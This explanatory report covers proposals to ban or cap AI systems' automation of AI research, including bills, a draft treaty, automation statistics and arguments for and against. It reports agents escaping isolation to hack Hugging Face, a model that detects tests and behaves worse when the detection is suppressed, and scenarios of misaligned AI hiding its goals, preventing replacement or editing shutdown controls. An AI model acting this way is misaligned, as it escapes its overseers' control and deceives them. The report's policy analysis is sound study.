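# Bans and graduated limits on AI systems developing AI

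## What does it mean to limit AI autonomy in AI development?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop the language models Claude and GPT, now give a large part of that work to AI agents. These are programs in which a language model writes code, runs it, reads the result and picks the next step without a person typing each instruction. Recursive self-improvement happens when AI systems improve the next AI systems, which then improve the ones after them. In the extreme case, called full recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

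Limiting AI autonomy in AI development means holding back, by law or agreement, some of the automation of AI research. A government could forbid unapproved self-improvement outright, or allow automation within set amounts, speeds or stages. Which makes sense depends a good deal on what the work is and how much of it people still do. The idea that AI could build better AI goes back at least to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion", but it has only recently become a practical matter. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a worry that people will understand and control less of the research and have less time to react to its results.

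### How a company builds a frontier model

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Building one takes many months, and the steps overlap.

A researcher starts with an idea for improving the training method or the data, tests it on a small model, and keeps the change if it works. AI agents are very good at carrying out such tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how the company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 the best Claude model achieved about a threefold speed-up. By April 2026 the figure was about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. (Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is.) Agents are weaker at choosing what to try. Anthropic collected 129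 moments at which one of its researchers had made a poor choice and asked its models for a better next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the newest model's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time.

To build training data, developers collect enormous amounts of text and other material, throw out most of the junk, and increasingly have models write new material. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, lists generating and filtering this data among the jobs that companies now delegate to AI.

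The model then goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict its data. This is the slowest step. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that runs can take three months or more. People approve the expense, while agents write much of the code and help keep the machines running. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the cluster. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates the same job would have taken a person two to three days.

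The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring signal rewards the better attempts. AI systems now often build the tasks and score the attempts. One company employee told the Georgetown workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself.

AI agents have also taken on work in evaluation, meaning tests of what the model can do and whether it behaves safely. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents produce test data and environments, then summarise, filter and analyse the results, and people read the summaries.

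AI companies usually use a new model internally before releasing it to the public. There, it joins the agents working on the next model. In August 2026, Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of their activity each week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of those.

The last step is release. Senior staff at the leading companies still make the final decision on this and on other choices to go ahead or stop.

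### From code completion to a closed loop

AI's role in AI development can range from completing a programmer's line of code to building its own successor, and AI companies have moved through much of that range quickly. Anthropic says its staff wrote code by hand until 2023, pasted in snippets from chatbots until 2025, and then began using agents that could edit whole files. Today's agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic calls the next stage "closing the loop" and gives no date for it.

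Several groups have tried to turn this range into a scale. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. They point out that full automation requires the top rung, but there may be little evidence of progress there until shortly before full automation happens. Another scale has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At its fourth level, "AI collaborates", agents do large chunks of work under close human direction. Anthropic estimates that more than 90% of its AI research work is at that level or higher.

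The company also reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February 2026. Chan and colleagues describe this share as work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. The figure therefore seems to measure how loosely people supervise the work, and it does not establish who may authorise the next training run. Pistillo and colleagues take the figure as a sign that high-level decisions, including safety assessments, are passing to agents. That may read too much into it, since they also find decision-making the least automated part of the process.

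A single autonomy level for a whole company can also hide differences between tasks. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model for mathematics and search, reports how nine of the model's core contributors rated AI autonomy in eleven kinds of research task on a scale of one to five. The reported levels range from two, where AI carries out a procedure that people have specified, to four, where it works independently towards a goal that people have set. The contributors rated operational tasks higher than design tasks. Nine people judging their own workflow is thin evidence, but the unevenness fits what the large companies report.

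AI companies also use the term "recursive self-improvement" differently, which matters for anyone drafting a law. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously. OpenAI has written that it could occur in a weaker form while people remain involved. Under OpenAI's usage, it has arguably begun.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

The most quoted figure comes from Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. That share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and it was above 90% by November 2026. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

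OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) compares the running time of agents with the working time of people. Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less time in total than the staff worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The company also sorted the agents' output by phase of research and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it. Over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

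OpenAI published a second account, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on November 18. The ratio had reached 5.7 agent workdays per human workday. The subtitle refers to the agents' uneven abilities, which are evident in the figures Udinmwen (2026) highlighted in the TechRadar article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, which involves running a trained model efficiently. OpenAI concluded that humans are "still central" to AI development.

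The share of code written by AI measures who typed the lines. Its rise from a few percent to over 80% in about fifteen months is a real change in how people work. But lines vary enormously in value, and agents make the low-value ones almost effortless to produce. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, made this argument in October 2025, with a guess that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive. Today's agents are much better than the ones its author had in mind, but Anthropic still concedes that its eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. Measured speed-ups are smaller, such as the 1.8-fold gain from one model to a newer one in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026).

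AI's share of the code can also rise without people doing any less. As a rough calculation from Anthropic's two figures, if an engineer's output grew eightfold and Claude wrote four-fifths of it, the remaining fifth would be 1.6 times everything that engineer merged in 2024. People wrote at most that much by hand, since some of the remainder is auto-generated. Much of the AI-written code may be work that nobody would otherwise have done. For example, Anthropic says Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

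Most importantly for any limit, the share of code written by AI doesn't show how much a human directed the work. Code is 100% AI-written whether an engineer dictates every function to an agent or tells it to "find something that improves the model" and goes home.

### Two families of limit

Unless it is lifted, a bright-line prohibition forbids any amount of a defined activity, such as letting an AI system train its successor without human approval. A graduated limit allows an activity up to a set amount, speed or stage, and a regulator can tighten or loosen it. For example, an autonomy cap limits the share of AI research that agents may do without human direction.

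Bans and graduated limits overlap at the extremes. A cap of zero is a ban, and a ban from which a regulator grants exemptions every week works much like a licence. Between these extremes, they differ in what enforcement requires. To enforce a ban, an inspector must determine whether the prohibited activity took place at all, so the activity has to be clearly defined. A graduated limit requires a measurement that stays reliable even when companies have strong incentives to distort it, and the share of code written by AI is a poor candidate.

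A graduated limit also covers only certain systems or activities, so work can shift to those it leaves out. In August 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, and the total hardly changed. This was a security measure, and the figures cover one week at one company. Still, anyone who wants to slow AI research by restricting particular models will have to account for researchers using the freed computing power elsewhere.

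### Rules and standards

Lawyers have an older distinction, between rules and standards, that is easy to confuse with the one between total and partial limits. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist, explained it as a difference in timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, as with a ban on driving above 55 miles an hour, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards, as with a ban on driving at excessive speed. A rule takes more work to write because someone has to settle its content in advance, but a standard takes more work each time a driver has to guess what it requires or a judge has to apply it. Rules therefore tend to work better where similar conduct comes up often, and standards where conduct is rare or varied.

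Both rules and standards can impose a total ban or a partial limit. A total ban written as a rule is a bright-line prohibition, such as "No AI agent may start a pretraining run." "No AI system may develop its successor without meaningful human control" is also a total ban, but it is a standard, so nobody can be sure what it forbids until an adjudicator decides what counts as meaningful. Among partial limits, a fixed 90-day delay between models is a rule, while a duty to automate research no faster than the company can oversee it is a standard.

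Kaplow's reasoning favors rules for some parts of AI development and case-by-case judgment for others. With tens of thousands of agents at work at any moment, no one can debate each action on its merits, so day-to-day limits more or less have to be rules. Decisions to begin a large training run or release a model come up far less often, so a regulator could judge each one on its facts. Rules also go out of date. A cap written in early 2025, when AI wrote a few percent of Anthropic's code, would have applied to a different kind of company by the summer of 2026.

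### The instruments

In June 2026 Anthropic said that a credible pause would have to specify what would trigger it, what would lift it, and who would adjudicate. The first two requirements also apply to the other instruments.

| Instrument | What it restricts | What triggers it | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright-line prohibition | A defined activity, such as an AI system training its successor without approval | Any attempt at the activity, however small | Specific permission, or repeal |
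| Autonomy cap | The share of AI research work that agents do without human direction | The measured share reaching the ceiling | A fall in the share, or a higher ceiling |
| Human-only stages | Who may perform or approve named steps, such as release | Work arriving at the named step | A person's decision in each case; removal of the step from the list |
| Waiting period | Use of a finished model to improve later models | Completion of the model | The passing of the set time, possibly along with safety tests |
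| Improvement-rate limit | How much more capable models may become in a given time | The measured gain reaching the ceiling | The start of the next period, or a higher ceiling |
| Conditional pause | Frontier development in general, or one part of it such as training | An agreed event, such as a serious incident | An agreed condition, which an adjudicator confirms |

A separate choice is what happens if no one acts. Under default-off authorization, the activity stays forbidden unless someone specifically permits it, so delay favours caution. A sunset clause makes a ban or a permission expire on a set date unless someone renews it, so the burden falls on whoever wants to keep the ban or continue the permitted activity.

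### How the question became public

This was mostly a subject for specialists until Anthropic's June 2026 paper. In it, Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that they expected Anthropic to use it if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Fortune (June 2026) reported this as a call for an industrywide pause and left out the condition.

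Chan and colleagues describe an incident involving about 1,200 internal OpenAI agents that were supposed to be doing hacking tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it tightened its controls.

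On July 28 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch and 1,324 by the time the programmer Willison wrote about it on his blog. Fortune (July 2026) named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) helps explain why people with that much authority would ask a government to help them slow down, reporting that no single company felt it could do so alone.

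The letter called for tools but did not specify which limit they should support. In September, Chan and co-authors including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Clark urged governments to develop ways to "steer and constrain" an intelligence explosion before one begins. The same month, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publicly report how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how computing power is allocated.

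## Why might AI-driven self-improvement be banned outright?

The employees who signed July's open letter wanted governments to be able to slow automated AI research. Others want governments to ban it, though they disagree about how much to ban and for how long.

### Who is asking for what

In a speech on September 7, 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, urged the countries that host AI companies to unite around "agreed red lines" (Euronews, 2026). In an open letter to governments and AI developers a week later, he called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and asked governments to require incident reports and verify what AI systems can do (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'*, 2026). Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, credits Türk with a stronger request, though for a temporary limit rather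 than a ban: countries should press companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have worked out how to make it safe.

Mark Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, endorsed the same temporary limit. The institute, a think tank, had called in 2023 for a pause on the largest AI experiments. In November its president, Anthony Aguirre, went further, saying that Anthropic should "immediately stop the drive for" self-improvement and push for a binding law that makes its competitors stop too (Future of Life Institute, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). He named no condition for starting again. The institute was publicising a joint statement whose signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. The passage it quotes asks people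 to curb Anthropic's political influence and reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance". That passage does not call for a ban, so not every signatory should be counted as supporting one.

A few researchers want to stop much more than AI-driven self-improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for an international halt to work on AI smarter than people, whether people or machines do the work. A ban on AI-driven self-improvement alone would let people keep building better models themselves.

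Concern about automated AI research extends well beyond those who would ban it. Of 25 leading AI researchers interviewed, 20 named it as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, according to *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026). The preprint contains much of the technical case for a ban, though Lermen doesn't call for one.

### Failures that pass to successors

If the AI agents that generate training data and score other models' attempts are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals people did not intend, they could pass the flaw on to the next model. That model would then do the same jobs for its own successor. Anthropic itself has warned that today's rare misalignment "could compound as the models build their successors" (quoted in Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

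People may not always be able to correct inherited flaws. Today, a company that discovers a problem can go back to an earlier model, retrain the new one or pause. Lermen argues that a misaligned system far more capable than people could hide its intentions and prevent its own replacement, which would rule out all of these remedies. A government can lift an unnecessary ban at any time but may be unable to undo such a failure.

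People might also miss the problem while they could still fix it. Lermen imagines 10,000 agents that each produce about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, or about a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading full time would get through about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of the output. If computing capacity doubles every seven months, they would be reading about a millionth by September 2030. Epoch AI, the research group behind that growth rate, has since put the doubling time nearer nine months, which would delay that point by about a year. People can have other AI systems summarise the output, but then they depend on the summaries.

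Some experimental evidence suggests that models can inherit flaws. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues used a model that preferred owls to generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour passed between models in the same way. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting points, so a company that pretrains each new model from scratch may avoid passing on flaws this way.

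The best objection to a ban is that a capable, misaligned system is dangerous whether people or AI agents built it. Under a ban, people could still build such a system themselves, while AI agents would be barred from building even harmless ones. Governments might do better to require thorough tests and a working off switch than to forbid a research method.

Supporters of a ban can argue that tests are becoming harder to trust. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model mentioned that it might be in a test in about 1% of the transcripts from one audit, but probes of its internal activity found signs that it recognised a test in about 29% of them. When researchers suppressed these signs, the model behaved somewhat worse, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

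This reply makes a ban more reasonable but leaves open when it should begin. The disaster Lermen describes requires an AI system to take over entire data centres without setting off alarms and to automate the supply chain for robots. AI systems have already done some of the earlier steps in isolation, such as mining cryptocurrency and copying an open model to another server in a controlled test. Someone who thinks governments could act quickly later has less reason to want a ban now. But the Future of Life Institute points to Anthropic's share-offering filing, in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated AI progress.

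### Unequal speed-up

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, while capability research tries to make them able to do more. Lermen argues that automation will speed up capability research more, because AI learns fastest when a computer can score the result, such as by testing whether code works. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best publicly reported model scored about 20% in 2024, and several models exceeded 85% by early 2026. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a model is honest or accepts correction, and a model that recognises an alignment test may behave well only for the test. Researchers also have to settle what "aligned" means, and what a system should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

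Some of the evidence in the preprint weakens the case for a ban. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has at least one benchmark. Anthropic has had agents work on using a weaker model to train a stronger one, known as weak-to-strong supervision, and a computer can score this kind of alignment research. There is also evidence against the concern that models behave well only in tests. A 2025 Google DeepMind evaluation found no concerning levels of stealth or situational awareness in the models of the time, and another study found that reasoning models gave unsafe answers more often when they judged a situation to be a test.

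Lermen also doesn't measure how much automation speeds up either kind of research. The rise in SWE-bench scores reflects better performance on problems with checkable answers, and people still did most of the research behind it. Research with checkable answers will plausibly speed up more too, but this is an inference.

The case for a ban depends heavily on how much more automation speeds up capability research than alignment research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people working without AI would need three years to build a dangerously capable system and four years to learn to control it, so control would come a year late. If automation made capability research four times as fast and alignment research twice as fast, they would take nine months and two years, and control would come 15 months late. But if automation doubled the speed of both, control would come only six months late,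 and a ban would lengthen the delay. Even where a ban helped, it would only cut the delay from 15 months to a year. Its supporters would still need another way to close the gap, such as more people working on alignment or limits on human capability research.

An obvious alternative is to put the agents to work on alignment. Lermen argues that this is circular, because people need a trustworthy AI system to oversee the agents, and alignment research has not yet produced one. That seems right for conceptual questions, but it is less convincing where people can check the answer themselves. For example, they can test a method for detecting sabotage on a model they have trained to sabotage its work.

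### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two of them had no way to make arrangements. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and almost everyone chose noon. These answers are focal points, which let people coordinate without talking because they stand out enough that each person expects the other to choose them.

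Schelling thought that countries at war settle on limits in much the same way. Both sides can understand "no gas" without discussing it, but with "some gas" they could disagree about how much, where and against whom. He made the same argument about nuclear weapons. A small one might do less damage than a large conventional raid, but both sides recognise "no nuclear weapons" as a limit, and there would be no obvious place to stop once one side had used any.

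One argument for an outright ban is that a limit of zero would leave much less to argue about than a percentage cap. If several countries agreed to let agents do 40% of AI research, a company that reached 43% could claim that it measures the share differently. Its rivals would then have to decide whether it was cheating and whether to exceed the cap themselves.

AI companies began automating some of their research years ago, so a ban on all automated AI research would have to reverse existing practice. The limit on nuclear weapons only had to preserve the existing situation. Governments could instead ban AI systems from building their successors with no human involvement, which no company is known to have allowed, but a company could satisfy that rule by having someone click "approve".

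Supporters of a ban can answer that people can create focal points. Schelling observed that a precedent or a mediator's suggestion can make one option stand out, so a treaty might do the same for a rule such as "a person must start every large training run." This is a good reason to write conspicuous rules, but some graduated limits are conspicuous too. Schelling noted that bargainers are drawn to round numbers, so a one-year waiting period might stand out as clearly as many bans.

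### Detecting a breach

Under an outright ban, one forbidden training run is enough to prove a breach, without measuring how much of the research AI agents do. This helps whistleblowers as well as inspectors, since a single log file could be the evidence.

Even light inspection can catch a breach that involves many work sessions. Suppose an inspector reads a random 1% of agents' sessions. If a forbidden project took 500 sessions, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, but the chance falls to about 18% if the project took 20. Both figures assume that the inspector would recognise a forbidden session and that the company has not hidden any.

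Companies would have strong reasons to hide forbidden training runs. Goldstein quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the incentive to defect quietly is "enormous". A forbidden run could use the same chips, code and agents as permitted work. A ban might also cut off information that governments get now. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily publish figures on how much research their agents do, and they would probably stop if those figures were evidence of a crime.

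One way to detect hidden work is to put inspectors inside the companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China. Both measures would make hidden work easier to find, but they would help enforce a cap as well as a ban. A ban has a more modest advantage over a cap, in that it leaves a company less room to dispute the meaning of what inspectors find.

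### The burden of proof

A company that wants to sell a new medicine must first show that it is safe, and many countries treat nuclear power plants in a similar way. A ban would apply this approach to self-improvement, so developers would have to prove it safe before going ahead, and governments would not have to prove harm. In his letter, Türk makes a moral argument for this, that no company should decide by itself which risks the rest of the world must accept. He also complains that a few men control the technology with hardly any check on them, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*.

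The other reason is that wrongly allowing self-improvement could do far more harm than wrongly banning it. Let *p* be the amount by which a ban would lower the probability of a catastrophe, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happened, and *D* the loss from the delay. On a simple expected-value calculation, a ban is worthwhile when *pL* > *D*. If the catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as the delay, a ban is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points.

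The *p* in this formula is easy to overestimate. The Future of Life Institute quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. His estimate covers every way that could happen, whereas *p* includes only the risk that the ban would remove. If companies evaded the ban, or the work moved to a country with weaker safety practices, *p* could be close to zero or negative.

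A ban on self-improvement "until it is safe" could last forever, because developers can't easily show that something is safe if nobody may try it. Regulators avoid this problem with medicines by allowing trials on small numbers of patients, and they could similarly let researchers study self-improvement in small, contained models. But nobody knows how well the results would carry over to frontier models, and a full-scale trial would itself be dangerous if some failures are irreversible.

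### Until when?

A permanent ban makes sense for someone who believes that people should never hand over AI development to AI systems, however good safety methods become. Most of the arguments above support only a temporary ban. If the problem is that alignment research lags behind, or that developers haven't shown their systems to be safe, the reason for the ban disappears once the research catches up or developers provide the evidence. Irreversibility justifies requiring very strong evidence before lifting the ban, but not keeping it regardless of the evidence. The focal-point argument can support a permanent ban, since companies may respect a line less if they expect it to move.

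A conditional ban needs a condition that someone can judge. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which concerns AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely. Brakel's condition for self-improvement is that the research to make it safe "has been done". Neither statement specifies who would decide whether its condition has been met. This matters because companies would want to declare the condition met as early as possible, and some opponents of AI would never accept that it had been. A permanent ban avoids this dispute but gives companies less reason to pay for the research that might make self-improvement safe.

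### The case against stopping

Many people could die if a ban delayed medical progress. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The length of the delay would depend on what the ban still allowed. Doctors and scientists could still use existing models, and people could still develop new ones. The ban would then prevent only the extra progress that self-improvement would bring, which may be large but is less than the whole value of AI.

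People who share the aims of a ban should probably worry most about losing safety research. In 2023, OpenAI announced a plan to build an automated alignment researcher and run it on vast amounts of computing power. AI systems also monitor other AI systems, which produce more material than people could ever read. A ban on all AI work on AI would stop these efforts along with the dangerous ones. Exempting safety research would help, but the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, and companies would have a strong incentive to describe their work as safety research.

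In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei also called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable because other companies and authoritarian countries would carry on. By September he had changed his mind about slowing down, and he now wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and have outsiders confirm this. But he still opposes halting training or technical progress. He thinks giving up the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

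Amodei's company, Anthropic, has a lot to lose from a ban. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accuses Anthropic of telling prospective investors that self-improvement is its "competitive advantage". That is a reason to be careful with Amodei's judgment of what is feasible, but hidden training runs would be a problem no matter who pointed them out.

Amodei's view of how to use the extra time is more helpful to supporters of a ban. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. He believes today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He also leaves open the option of forgoing self-improvement, writing that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

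## What exactly would a ban forbid?

A ban on self-improvement has to define it, and AI companies themselves don't agree on what the term means. Four proposals define the forbidden activity in very different ways. To see what each would stop, take five activities at an imaginary AI company:

- An agent speeds up a kernel, a small program that carries out one kind of calculation on an AI chip.
- A model writes training data for its successor.
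- Agents run a thousand small experiments on training methods, and a person picks the winner.
- Agents choose what to research next, and a person signs off.
- Agents launch a full training run alone.

Leading companies already use AI agents to speed up code, write training data and run experiments. Suppose each small experiment takes 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and the full training run takes 10²⁶, a million times as many.

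### Models that improve themselves

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has proposed the most direct ban on self-improvement. In late September 2026 he gave the broadcaster CNBC a summary of his planned Human Control Over AI Act. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban models that "recursively self-improve" or change their "core objectives", containment controls or shutdown controls "on their own". The ban would last until the government set up safeguards and an agency approved "the activity". Khanna had not yet introduced the bill, and Stan's outlet had not seen it, so the final wording may differ.

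Read literally, "self-improve" doesn't cover a model that trains its successor, because the successor is a different model. Agents could therefore launch a full training run without any model improving itself. Khanna presumably doesn't intend this, and the word "recursively" suggests he means to include successors, but the bill would be safer if it mentioned them.

It is also unclear whether "on their own" applies to self-improvement or only to changes in objectives and controls. If it applies to self-improvement, the company could escape the ban by having a person pick the best of the thousand experiments. If it doesn't, the ban might cover a kernel that an agent sped up at an engineer's request, since a faster kernel helps train the next model.

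The wording on shutdown controls is much clearer. An agent that rewrites its own off switch has broken the rule, and an inspector could find the edit in a log. "Core objectives" are harder to inspect because they emerge from training and aren't written in the model's code.

Stan lists criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards and for people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system, but no specific penalty for letting a model improve itself.

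### Systems that are too capable

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. The bill did not yet have a number that day, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. That Congress ends in early January 2027, and the bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by then.

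The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, whether people or AI agents built it. The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill as introduced covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). Both versions also cover systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

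The newer definition is narrower, but its comparison with humans is still vague. A model might beat the average adult at most tasks and lose to specialists at many of them. Whether it meets the definition might also depend on whether a regulator counts programming as one task or fifty.

None of the five activities would break the permanent ban unless it produced a superintelligent system. But the bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, which Stan describes as systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The pause would clearly stop the company's full training run, even if people did all the work. It is less clear whether a small experiment counts as work on an advanced system if its results might later help build one.

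Reporters also differ on how the bill treats a system that can modify its own functions. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including this ability. Stan, citing the bill's official summary, describes the ability as a warning sign. If it is grounds for a ban, the company's agents might be illegal, since a capable coding agent can often edit the software that runs it. If it is only a warning sign, the company could keep using the agents while the department monitored them.

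After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before releasing it to the public. A developer could still use an unreleased model internally to build the next one, unless the department's rules for those plans prevented it.

### Improvement without human authorisation

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. One limit its organisers gave as an example is a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization".

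This example could forbid either an ability or an action. A ban on the ability would prevent a company from building a system that could start its own training run, even if the system always asked for permission first. A ban on only the action would let the company build the system as long as someone authorised what it did. The example also doesn't specify who must give the authorisation, so one of the company's own managers might be enough.

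Chinese and Western scientists had proposed a stronger version in Beijing in March 2024, which required human "approval and assistance". It also covered creating new systems of similar or greater ability, which closes the loophole for successors. "Assistance" requires a person to contribute something, though typing a single command might count.

### Large training runs and dangerous research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), contains a complete draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Khanna consulted on his bill, and presented a shorter version at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. No government has adopted the treaty, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

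The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and further training of existing models above 10²³. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval at the training facility for any run above 10²². These limits are far stricter than the Sanders and Casar pause. The open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is over the treaty's limit but at most half the bill's threshold.

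Companies can also make models more capable with better methods, so the treaty would restrict what it calls dangerous AI research, including improvements to training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or "dramatically reduce" the computing resources needed. The restriction would apply to research by people as well as by AI agents, so having a person choose or approve the research would not exempt it.

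Whether the thousand small experiments need inspectors' approval depends on the definition of a training run. Together they take 10²³ operations, ten times the level at which a run needs approval, but each takes only a hundredth of that level. The draft's definition includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which a developer trains many versions of a model to find the best settings. An inspector could therefore treat the experiments as one large run, but the company could insist that they were separate.

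Scher and colleagues warn that checking what an existing model is doing is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. In 2025 they did not think this mattered much yet, because existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance AI research substantially. Agents now do much of the research at leading companies, so inspectors would need a way to find forbidden research among the ordinary work of existing models. The draft leaves most of the methods to be developed later.

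### The five activities compared

The table takes the Sanders and Casar bill during its pause, and assumes that the company is building a model above 10²⁵ operations.

| Activity | Khanna bill | Sanders and Casar bill | Red-lines wording | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent speeds up a kernel | Unclear: may count as self-improvement | Unclear: may not count as work on the model | Probably allowed, as the gain is small | Unclear: depends on whether the saving is "dramatic" |
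| Model writes training data | Unclear: the data improves a successor | Probably forbidden | Allowed if a person authorises it | Above 10²² operations, only with approved techniques |
| Agents run experiments, person picks the winner | Unclear: a person takes part | Unclear: each experiment is small | Allowed if a person authorises it | Probably forbidden if the aim is a much better training method |
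| Agents choose the direction, person signs off | Unclear: the sign-off may be enough | Unclear: planning may not count as development | Allowed | Forbidden if the research is restricted, whoever chose it |
| Agents launch a full run alone | Forbidden until approved, if successors count | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

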